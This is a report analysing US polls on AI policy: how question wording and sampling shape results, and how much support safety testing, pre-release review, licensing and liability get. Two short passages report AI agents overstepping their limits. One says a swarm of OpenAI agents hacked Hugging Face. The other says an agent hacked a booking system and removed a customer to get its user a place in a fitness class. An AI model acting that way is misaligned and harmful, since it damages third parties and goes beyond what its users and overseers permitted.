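# Which AI policy demands win public support: the polling evidence

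## How do pollsters measure support for an AI policy?

Polls on artificial intelligence (AI) policy ask a sample of people what governments and companies should do about AI. A poll might ask whether developers should have to test a new system before releasing it, or whether a town should accept a data center, a large building full of computers that run AI. Pollsters asked Americans a few such questions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and have asked many more since 2023, as Congress, the states and the White House argued over which rules to write. Campaigners, companies and legislators quote the results. Most of the polling covers the United States.

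Some poll questions are about a specific demand, one that names who must do what, so that an outsider could later tell whether it had happened. An example is "Companies must submit their most advanced models to the government before release" (a model is the trained program at the core of an AI system). Other questions are about a general warning, such as that AI is dangerous, that it needs rules, or that somebody should act. Headline writers often treat the two kinds of percentage as interchangeable. To tell them apart, a reader needs the poll's topline, the published list of its exact questions and overall results.

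The measures that pollsters have tested most often are these:

- safety testing, in which a company must check its most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release;
- outside review, in which government experts or independent auditors do the checking;
- licensing or pre-approval, in which a company needs official permission to build or release a powerful model;
- legal liability, which makes developers pay for harm that their systems cause;
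- a pause or ban on more powerful AI, or on superintelligence (AI that would surpass humans at nearly all mental tasks, though polls define it in different ways);
- an "off switch" or some other proof that people can control the strongest systems;
- limits on new data centers, usually in the respondent's own area;
- preemption, a federal law that stops states from making their own AI rules;
- shared safety standards with other countries;
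- export controls that keep AI software and hardware from China, Russia and other rivals;
- legal protection for AI company employees who report dangers;
- labels on AI-generated political ads, and parental controls on chatbots.

### Three ways to ask

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research firm that advocates stronger oversight of AI, used all three common question formats in one survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) lists every question in full.

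A support/oppose question describes one proposal and asks whether the respondent favors it. For example, AIPI told people that Congress was considering a bill to make companies run safety tests on the most powerful AI systems before releasing them. Respondents read one sentence from supporters, who expect tests to prevent large-scale harm, and one from opponents, who fear slower innovation and too much government control. Then they chose support, oppose or not sure. This format comes closest to a vote on a bill. But respondents don't compare the proposal with alternatives, so the same person can support a voluntary scheme, a compulsory scheme and a ban in separate questions without showing which one they prefer.

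An agree/disagree question asks whether respondents agree with a statement. AIPI's shortest was "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." The question gives no opposing argument and doesn't specify who would install the switch or who could use it. The format also encourages acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some statements combine two claims. Another AIPI statement was that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. A respondent who believes the first half but distrusts Congress has no good answer.

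A forced-choice question asks people to choose between two or more positions. AIPI, for example, asked whether people preferred voluntary review, in which companies may let the government test an advanced model before release, or required review, in which they must. A tendency to say yes doesn't favor either option. But the result depends on which alternative the pollster offers and how the pollster describes it, which can change the figures by many points. People who would prefer something else entirely can only answer "not sure".

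In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) describes the survey's design a little more favorably than the topline supports. It says it measured policy preferences mainly through forced choices, with each option set against its strongest objection. In the topline, 12 of the 23 policy questions are forced choices, eight are support/oppose and three are agree/disagree. All eight support/oppose questions include an argument from each side, but only three of the 12 forced choices do; the other nine just describe the options. For example, in the choice between "no regulation" and "regulatory guardrails", the description of guardrails mentions the bioweapons they should prevent, while the description of no regulation mentions no benefit.

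The firm also says it ran split-sample experiments, usually called split-ballot experiments. Randomly chosen groups get different wordings, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the wording. The topline lists a reduced number of respondents for only two questions, both about party and past vote, so an outsider cannot tell which policy questions AIPI split, or how.

### Random samples and volunteers

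Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, also polled Americans on AI in June 2026, but recruited its respondents very differently. Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes the process. Pew draws households at random from the Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter with a payment in advance and invites the adult whose birthday comes next. Those who join then answer surveys regularly, nearly all online and a few by telephone. For the June survey, the research company SSRS approached 4,069 panel members for Pew, and 3,488 answered.

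Pew uses a probability sample, which means it picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone and so has a fair idea of each person's chance of selection. Few of the people picked end up answering. About 12% of households respond to the recruitment survey, 74% of the people then invited agree to join the panel, 40% of those were still active by June, and 86% of the active members answered this survey. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. Pew therefore has to weight its results, counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on age, education, race, religion, party, internet use, confirmed 2024 vote and several other traits.

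AIPI recruited its respondents through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for opt-in online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. Voters who had never joined a panel could not be selected, and the chance of selection for any other voter is unknown. AIPI weighted the answers by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. This works well enough if panel members resemble other voters of the same age, education and politics, but weighting can't correct for further differences that affect their views on AI.

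How much people use AI may skew polls of volunteers on survey websites. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults from a probability panel what AI would do to the United States over ten years. In its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative impact, against 29% of heavy users. Volunteers probably include too many heavy users, and AIPI does not weight on internet use as Pew does, so its figures may understate worry about AI. The effect on policy questions may be smaller. The two groups differed by only eight points (71% to 63%) on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and that gap could be due to chance.

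To defend its method, AIPI cites a 2023 test in which it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording and target population. The results were close, but YouGov also polls mainly people who signed up, so the test compared two groups of volunteers.

Pew's survey also represents a different population from AIPI's: all adults rather than likely voters. AIPI asked about 2024 vote choice only among the 823 respondents who had voted. They were 82% of the sample, but voters make up 95% of the weighted results. The weighting seems to have reduced the non-voters' share considerably, which would make the estimates less precise.

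### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone could move a result, usually at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error is largest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters report it for *p* = 0.5. For a sample of 1,007 people, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007), or about 3.1 percentage points.

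AIPI reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points for its 1,007 voters, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about ±3.1. The gap comes from weighting. When some respondents count for much more than others, the average depends on fewer people and varies more from sample to sample. A simple random sample with a margin of 4.2 points would have (0.98 / 0.042)² members, or about 545, so AIPI's weighted sample is roughly as precise as 545 people picked at random. Statisticians call the ratio between the two sample sizes, here about 1.85, the design effect.

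Weighting reduces the precision of probability samples too, as the Annenberg survey's design effect of 1.67 shows. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, lost more precision on its web panels in February 2026, judging by the margin in its *AI Principles* (2026). Fox News (2026) gave a margin of only ±3 for 1,002 registered voters picked at random from a national voter file. That is the simple formula's figure, rounded, so it probably leaves out the effect of weighting. The printed margins of Fox News and AIPI come from different calculations, so they aren't directly comparable.

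| Survey, 2026 | How people came into it | People | Margin, simple formula | Margin reported | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | random, by address | 3,488 | ±1.7 | ±1.8 | about 3,000 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | probability panel | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.5 | about 790 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | opt-in panels | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | about 545 |
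| FLI, February | web panels | 1,004 | ±3.1 | ±4.7 | about 435 |
| Fox News, May | random, from voter file | 1,002 | ±3.1 | ±3 | unclear |

*The simple-formula margins and the last column are arithmetic from the published sample sizes and margins.*

Margins of error are much larger for subgroups. AIPI's sample included about 339 Republicans. Even a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of ±5.3 points. If weighting reduced the Republicans' effective sample size by the same proportion as the whole sample's, it would be about 183, and the margin would be about ±7.2. Pew reports ±2.8 for its 1,513 Republicans and Republican leaners.

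Sample size matters for AIPI's prominent claim that partisan differences on AI safety are negligible. In its poll, agreement with the off-switch statement was five points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. With samples this small, the true difference could plausibly range from two points higher among Republicans to twelve points higher among Democrats. The poll does show that large majorities in both parties agreed with the statement, but it is too small to show that the parties support it equally.

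Margins of error assume random selection. For an opt-in panel, the margin shows how much results would vary if the volunteers were a random sample, but it doesn't account for the ways volunteers differ from everyone else. Margins of error also exclude the effects of question wording, whatever the type of sample.

### Who polls, and who pays

Several organizations that regularly poll on AI have no stake in a particular bill, including Pew and Annenberg. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, ran a national survey in September 2026, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Quinnipiac University in Connecticut released its own poll that month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Fox News hires a Democratic firm and a Republican firm to run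 its polls together.

Gallup and YouGov poll both for themselves and for clients, so readers cannot tell from the company's name alone who chose the questions. Gallup conducted its September 2025 survey jointly with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to study technological competition with China. YouGov has polled on AI for itself, for AIPI, and for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption.

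Advocacy groups also conduct or commission polls. In *New Polling* (2026), the AI Policy Institute describes its job as educating policymakers and the public, and presents surveys from competitive House districts and eight states, including North Carolina, Georgia and Michigan, where findings might get a candidate's attention. The Future of Life Institute commissions polls, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards in Washington. Data for Progress is a progressive polling firm and think tank. Business groups and think tanks close to the technology industry poll too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose funders include technology companies, published a survey on AI weapons in February 2026.

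A sponsor can shape what the public hears without falsifying anything, by choosing which proposals to test, which arguments to attach and which results to announce. Anyone who compiles polls also chooses which ones to include. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) lists dozens of polls and opens by asserting that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development. Few of those polls asked whether people oppose AI's development. Most asked whether they want more rules or a slower pace. In one, by Ipsos, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, while 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. The collection is a useful index of who asked what, but its summary is campaign material.

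### The general mood

Americans became wary of AI before pollsters asked them most of these policy questions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 37% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, and 52% in June 2026. Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 (38%) and the summer of 2023 (52%), just after ChatGPT appeared, and the figure has hardly changed since. Pew reworded the question after 2021, as a footnote in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records, but the figure was still 38% in December 2022 with the new wording, so the change cannot explain the jump. More Americans want government action on AI than are worried about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said in February and March that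 the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The summer wave found 68%, a difference that chance could explain. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in October that 66% wanted more regulation, according to its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AP-NORC's September survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). These polls had different sponsors and samples and asked different questions, but their results are similar. Yet 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively in February, up from 62% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

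## How much support do safety testing and outside review get?

Many Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI well, but large majorities want someone to check the most powerful systems. In four polls between May and September 2026, support for safety tests, outside review or published test results ranged from 59% to 89%, and opposition stayed below 30%. Some of the variation in support reflects real differences between the proposals, but much of it comes from how the pollsters designed their questions.

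### What the pollsters asked

The highest figures come from *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults that the survey company Verasight conducted on June 18 and 19 and paid for itself. It found that 89% supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent outside evaluators to review those systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". Respondents chose from four answers, ranging from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with no "not sure" option. The questions mentioned no cost or opposing argument.

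Much of this stated support was strong, with 55% strongly supporting publishing results, 53% independent review and 45% the power to block. Older people were the most supportive. For example, 63% of those aged 65 and over strongly supported publishing results, compared with 47% of adults under 30.

In a Quinnipiac University poll that asked about standards rather than tests, 86% supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The poll interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27 and had a margin of error of ±3.5 points, according to *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal.

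The slowdown mentioned in the question probably wasn't a sacrifice for most of these respondents, because they likely wanted slower development already. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do about the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose slowing down.

In the same poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to set guardrails for AI (74% very important), and 81% put safety ahead of innovation. Three in four had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Claims Journal also reports that 72% would oppose a new data center in their community, up from 65% in March, and that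 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China.

Quinnipiac interviewed people after two events that happened too late to affect the other polls. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, later promised to slow work on the most advanced models. These events may have raised the 86%. But the general mood had not changed much. In the same poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac calls little changed from March.

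Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) covers only Republican voters. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 750 of them from May 8 to 10, with a margin of error of ±4 points. Asked which approach to oversight they preferred, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% wanted companies to test voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing standards, mandatory or voluntary. The question also had no "not sure" option.

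In separate questions, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) found that 85% of these Republicans favored independent third-party audits. About 76% supported federal testing of advanced systems for national security risks before release, and 81% would let the government delay a release if national security experts found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat.

The design of ARI's survey encouraged support for testing and review. ARI first asked how concerned people were that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit AI to harm Americans. Its question on federal testing then described the plan as one that President Trump was considering, a strong cue for a sample of Republicans. Another question offered a choice between a safety review like the one for new medicines (50%) and government approval before release (41%). The only other answer was "neither" (9%), so Republicans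 who favored voluntary testing could not choose it.

The group had an immediate use for the results. That same week, it had written to the White House recommending mandatory testing, passing security reviews as a condition of federal contracts, and a permanent enforcement office in the Department of Commerce, according to Rocco in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*.

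The lowest figures come from AIPI's June poll of likely voters. Three of its support/oppose questions, which all gave an argument from each side and allowed "not sure", were about testing:

- the bill in Congress to make companies run safety tests before release: 71% support, 13% oppose;
- a formal safety review of the most advanced models before release: 65% to 19%;
- tests by government experts, before release, for risks such as help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks: 59% to 23%.

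In its question on formal review, AIPI told voters that some White House officials were considering an executive order. But according to *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, Trump had already signed one on June 2, eight days before the poll began, directing agencies to set up a voluntary pre-release framework for advanced models. AIPI may have meant a second, stricter order, but voters had no way to tell.

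An earlier poll falls in the middle of the range. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, had the pollster Bullfinch ask 2,000 adults in September 2025 whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. Support was similar in a University of Maryland survey the same summer, with 79% for government certification and 78% for audits, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025).

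| Sponsor and date | Proposal | Format | Support | Oppose | Undecided | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Publish safety-test results | support/oppose | 89% | 11% | not offered | 89% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Independent review before deployment | support/oppose | 89% | 11% | not offered | 89% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Federal power to block a risky system | support/oppose | 80% | about 20% | not offered | 80% |
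| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if slower | support/oppose | 86% | 9% | about 5% | 91% |
| ARI, May 2026 (Republicans) | Independent third-party audits | support/oppose | 85% | 7% | 8% | 92% |
| ARI, May 2026 (Republicans) | Federal testing before release | support/oppose | 76% | 12% | 11% | 86% |
| ARI, May 2026 (Republicans) | Independent testing required by law | forced choice | 71% | 29% (17% voluntary, 12% none) | not offered | 71% |
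| Demand Progress, September 2025 | Proof of safety before release | yes/no | 76% | 12% | 12% | 86% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Company safety tests before release | support/oppose | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Formal review before release | support/oppose | 65% | 19% | 15% | 77% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | National-security tests by government experts | support/oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |
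| AIPI, June 2026 | Required rather than voluntary review | forced choice | 65% | 22% (voluntary) | 14% | 75% |

*The last column is arithmetic from the published figures: support divided by everyone who took a side. So are the undecided share for Quinnipiac, the opposition to Verasight's blocking item, and ARI's 76%, which comes from the counts in its topline.*

### Why support runs from 59% to 89%

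The lack of a "not sure" option explains part of the gap. Verasight's respondents often chose that kind of option when they had it. On whether the government or the companies should have the final say in a safety dispute, 49% chose the government, 16% the companies, and 35% weren't sure. A third said they didn't know enough to judge the rules that AI companies have proposed for themselves. And when Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. These respondents are unlikely to have all had firm views on third-party evaluation, so some of the 89% were probably undecided people who found "support" the more natural answer.

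Leaving undecided people out of every poll narrows the range from 30 points to about 20. That assumes they would split as everyone else did, which nobody knows. If all the undecided voters in AIPI's poll were instead counted as in favor, support for company testing would rise from 71% to 87%, about the same as Verasight's figures, but support for tests by government experts would reach only 77%. So at least 12 of the 30 points must have a cause other than undecided voters.

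Offering a "not sure" option can make similar poll results look different, as Republicans' answers show. When AIPI asked them to choose between required and voluntary review, 62% picked required, 24% picked voluntary, and 14% weren't sure. Among those who took a side, 72% favored required review. ARI offered no "not sure" option, and its Republican respondents split 71% to 29% in favor of required testing. The match is partly luck, because ARI asked about independent testing, added a no-testing option, and polled a month earlier, and AIPI's Republican sample is small.

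Support also depends on who does the testing. In AIPI's poll, 71% of voters supported tests run by companies and 59% of the same voters supported tests by government experts, though opponents made much the same case against both, that they would slow development and give the government too much power. In ARI's poll, independent audits did about eight points better than federal testing, even with Trump's name attached to the federal plan. In Gallup's September 2025 survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. Support for independent testing fits the low confidence in government that Pew measured and Quinnipiac's finding on company leaders, since the word "independent" appeals to people who trust neither.

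People agree much less about which institution should be in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, who split almost evenly over whether the tech industry itself (28%), the states (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee AI, with 11% choosing the president. Support may also depend on who runs the government. With the Trump administration in office, AIPI found more support for government testing among Republicans (65%) than among Democrats (56%), though the party samples were small enough that this gap could be chance. Support for tests run by companies was 72% in both parties.

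The 59% may include voters who want binding rules and disliked a scheme that sounded voluntary. AIPI described the government tests as something that federal officials had "been working with major AI companies" to arrange, and didn't suggest that companies had to take part. AIPI didn't ask people why they were opposed, so its poll doesn't show how many thought the scheme too weak and how many thought it too intrusive.

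It is less clear how the stated purpose of the tests affects support. AIPI's question about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks got the least support of its three, but ARI's audits, which also had a national security purpose, got 85%. Mentioning national security therefore probably doesn't lower support by itself. Only a split-ballot experiment could measure its effect, and none of these sponsors published one on testing.

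The source of the respondents seems to matter less. Verasight combines random recruitment by mail and text message with online targeting, while AIPI used only opt-in panels. Quinnipiac's interviewers called randomly generated landline and cellphone numbers for its May 2026 national survey (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). AIPI's figures are the lowest in the table, the opposite of what we would expect if opt-in panels exaggerated support for testing. The difference between adults and voters also looks minor, since registered voters in the Demand Progress poll were only three points more likely than all adults to say yes (79% to 76%).

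Phone polls record fewer undecided people when interviewers leave "not sure" out of the answers they read aloud, because few people volunteer that they have no opinion. Only about 5% gave no answer on Quinnipiac's standards question.

The remaining difference is whether the polls presented opposing arguments. AIPI always did, while Verasight and ARI never did in their questions on testing. AIPI also gave respondents an easy way to avoid taking a side, so the published results can't show whether that or the opposing arguments lowered support more.

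### What the questions leave open

None of these pollsters asked respondents which models the rules should cover. Verasight asked about companies' "most powerful AI systems", and AIPI and ARI about the "most advanced" ones, which respondents could take to mean anything from the latest ChatGPT to a military system. Quinnipiac's wording has no such limit. Read literally, it would apply independent standards to every company that develops AI, including a start-up that makes a scheduling assistant. Legislators have to specify which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 testing bill on which rival polls gave opposite results, defined them by computing power and training cost.

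What counts as passing is just as vague. Demand Progress asked whether companies should "prove their systems are safe", which is a far stronger demand than running some tests and may be impossible to meet at present. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for a new bill partly on the grounds that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model to find its weaknesses but still can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. A voter who supports "safety tests" may be picturing something like a car crash test, with a fixed procedure and a score, but no comparable test exists yet for the most powerful AI models.

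"Independent" also needs defining. According to the same article, the strongest independent testing comes from three small organizations, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate with the companies. An evaluator with a few days' access to a finished model and one with the company's internal records could both fit the wording of Verasight's question. Pollsters haven't asked who should choose or pay the evaluator.

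The 89% support for independent review isn't support for a particular law, either. Illinois has passed the first state requirement for annual third-party audits of the most advanced models, according to Mintz, but an annual audit isn't a review before deployment. Trump's June order covers the period before release but is voluntary. Under a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, which the Washington Examiner article supports, licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to the federal testing office at least twice a year. That office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already has testing agreements with several large companies. Of the voters AIPI polled, 64% wanted Congress to give the office a permanent legal basis, 17% were opposed and 20% were unsure.

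Most of the questions also don't cover what happens if a model fails a test. AIPI's 71% support is for a bill that requires companies to test their models, and the description doesn't specify whether a company could release one that failed. Verasight's other item with 89% support, publishing the results, would let customers and reporters react but would not stop anyone from selling the product. Under the Obernolte–Trahan bill, a verifier who found a model too dangerous could not block it directly. A state or federal attorney general would have to ask a court to do so.

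Pollsters who asked about stopping a release left different details unspecified. In Verasight's poll, 80% supported a power to block a system found to pose "a risk", but the question didn't specify who would make that finding or how big the risk must be, and every AI system poses some risk. In ARI's poll, 81% of Republicans supported delaying a release if national security experts find a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, until the company or someone else deals with it. ARI's question has the most complete description of a failed test in any of these polls, but it doesn't cover what happens when the experts disagree.

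## Do voters back licensing, a power to block releases, and legal liability?

A failed safety test won't stop an AI release unless somebody has the authority to act on it. Campaigners have proposed several ways to give somebody that authority, but pollsters often don't distinguish between them.

The proposals differ most clearly when officials do nothing. Under licensing, the model stays unreleased because the company needs permission first. Under a power to block, the company can release the model unless an agency finds a danger and orders a stop. Legal liability leaves the decision to the company but lets people harmed by the model sue for compensation.

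Poll questions on these proposals, like those on testing, leave out details such as which companies the rule covers and what counts as proof of safety. Respondents also have to guess whether a company must apply for a license before training a model or before selling it, and whether it can appeal a blocked release in court.

### Permission before release

The word "license" does not appear in the topline of the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll. The closest option was "required review", but under that wording a company could fail the review and still release the model.

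AIPI asked about something closer to a license in January 2025, when it polled 1,228 people for Transformer, a publication about AI. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% chose an approach that would require companies to follow safety and security standards and get approval from a government board before deployment. The board would certify that companies had properly accounted for extreme risks. Only 7% preferred no regulation, and 20% were unsure. Support was 74% in both parties.

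Such a board would in effect issue licenses, but the 73% doesn't measure support for the board alone, because the poll had no option for people who wanted safety standards but disliked the board. In June 2026, AIPI asked respondents to choose between a similar package of standards, without the board, and no regulation. The standards got 78% and no regulation got 8%. This roughly suggests that the board mattered little, since the five-point difference in support could come from chance or from the 17 months between the polls. Most respondents in both polls were probably choosing rules over no rules.

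An earlier figure is higher but harder to interpret. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* of June 2024, 80% of 1,481 voters backed allowing the release of new models only after a government oversight board had certified the company's precautions. The press release describes a forced choice between four approaches, but 24% backed self-regulation, so the two shares add up to 104%. Respondents could apparently endorse more than one approach, so the 80% may include people who preferred a different one.

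The polls on blocking releases are simpler to interpret because the pollsters asked about blocking separately from other rules. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 80% of respondents would let the federal government block a risky system.

### The comparison with medicines

Pollsters often explain approval of AI models by comparing it with drug approval, since most people know that new drugs need official clearance. In June 2026, AIPI told voters that some officials feared red tape and slower innovation, while others thought the most advanced models might need a safety review like the one for new drugs. Voters then chose between two approaches. Under "light-touch oversight", the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models and would step in mainly after problems occurred. Under "safety review", it would create a formal review process for the most advanced models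 before their wide release. Voters preferred safety review by 68% to 20%, with 12% unsure. It had the support of 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans.

The comparison to medicines seems to have added little. In the same poll, AIPI offered two similar choices without mentioning medicines, and the review option won by 65% to 22% and by 69% to 19%. But the same people answered all three questions in a row, so their earlier answers may have influenced the later ones.

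The comparison to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also suggests stronger oversight than AIPI's option described. The FDA, which approves medicines in the United States, weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular condition, using evidence from trials in patients, and it can refuse approval. AIPI's option mentioned a review process but not a power to refuse. A general-purpose AI model has no particular condition to treat, so reviewers would have to decide which of its many uses to judge. Voters who chose review could have been picturing anything from years of trials to a form that the company fills in.

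Americans for Responsible Innovation offered Republicans a medicine-style review and government approval as alternatives, even though drug reviews end in government approval. The review polled nine points higher, so the comparison to medicine may make approval sound milder than the word "approval" does.

Journalists can leave out the alternative when they report a forced-choice poll question. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram opinion article *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 68% would support a formal review process, but doesn't mention that AIPI's respondents were choosing between that and a light touch. The omission makes little difference here, because 65% supported formal review when AIPI asked about it alone.

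Other pollsters have also compared AI regulation to drug regulation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which briefs respondents on a proposal before asking about it, likened government tests of AI to tests of new drugs in the July 2025 survey that found 79% support. The program's February 2024 version of the proposal covered software that makes important decisions about people in areas such as healthcare, banking, housing and employment. Such software is a different target from the most advanced general models and is easier to picture. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, about 73% wanted regulation "like pharmaceuticals".

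Pollsters began comparing AI regulation to the FDA's role before most AI policy polling took place, and the early results differed widely. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about having a federal agency regulate the use of AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices", and 55% were in favor and 41% opposed. Three months later, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 adults a very similar question and estimated that 70% were in favor and 21% opposed.

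The wording can't account for much of that 15-point gap. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, but such an alarming description should have raised support for an agency. Either the sample or the news could have raised support in the Rethink Priorities poll. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online pool of volunteers, and adjusted the results to match the population. It asked its question after technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI research, and the same survey asked about that letter.

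Both figures are now mainly of historical interest. Only 60% of Monmouth's respondents had heard of products such as ChatGPT, according to Stein-Perlman's *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (2023). An agency that regulates the "use" of AI would not necessarily license developers. Later in 2023, AIPI and YouGov found 56% support for a federal agency to regulate AI, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*. They also found 64% support for a government organization to audit AI.

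### Who should hold the power

In a June 2026 AIPI poll, voters preferred government-led AI safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, with 14% unsure. Under the government-led option, the federal government would set standards for the most advanced models and check compliance. Under the company-led option, AI companies would write their own standards and judge whether they were meeting them. Majorities of both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (61%) chose the government-led option.

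The 62% majority for government-led standards seems to conflict with Pew's February survey, in which 67% doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. If the same people had answered both polls, at least 29% would have picked government-led standards while doubting that the government could regulate effectively (62 + 67 − 100 = 29).

Those people can hold both views without contradiction. AIPI asked whether the government or companies should regulate AI, and Pew asked how well the government would do it. A voter can expect the government to regulate badly and still prefer that to companies regulating themselves.

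Distrust of companies alone doesn't explain this result, however. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 59% of adults lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, eight points fewer than lacked confidence in the government. If AIPI's voters had just chosen whichever side they trusted more, the companies should have done much better than 24%. The job of setting standards probably mattered too, since people generally expect a regulator to do it, even a mediocre one, and AIPI's description made the companies' conflict of interest obvious.

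Low confidence can also mean that people expect the government to do too little. The large share who told Annenberg that it had done too little on AI fits that reading. Pew's figure is also partly a judgment on whoever is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share lacking confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. A Democrat who distrusts Trump's officials can still want federal standards that outlast them.

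AIPI's 62% looks less solid beside polls that offered more than two choices. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) reports an April survey of 2,840 voters on who should be responsible for AI safety. AI companies came first with 43%, followed by the government (28%) and an independent third party (26%). Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May poll that let voters assign responsibility to several institutions at once. In that poll, 54% gave a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that respondents in a September CBS/YouGov survey also wanted companies and the government to share responsibility.

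Companies probably do well in these polls largely because of the word "responsible." Car makers are responsible for building safe cars, but few people think they should write the crash standards. Verasight's respondents did not favor self-regulation, since 91% wanted some government regulation of AI and 57% wanted significant regulation.

The government does better when pollsters ask who should make or enforce the rules. It led the companies by a wide margin when Verasight asked in June who should have the final say in a safety dispute. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Still, AIPI's question did not offer an independent body as an option, and Verasight's April result suggests that such a body would have drawn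 support from both sides.

### Legal responsibility for harm

Poll questions about AI liability leave much to the respondent, including who should be held liable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man in Australia asked his AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer might blame the man, the company that trained the model or another firm involved in running it.

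A liability law also needs a legal standard. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Axios describes the choice between the two as a core dispute.

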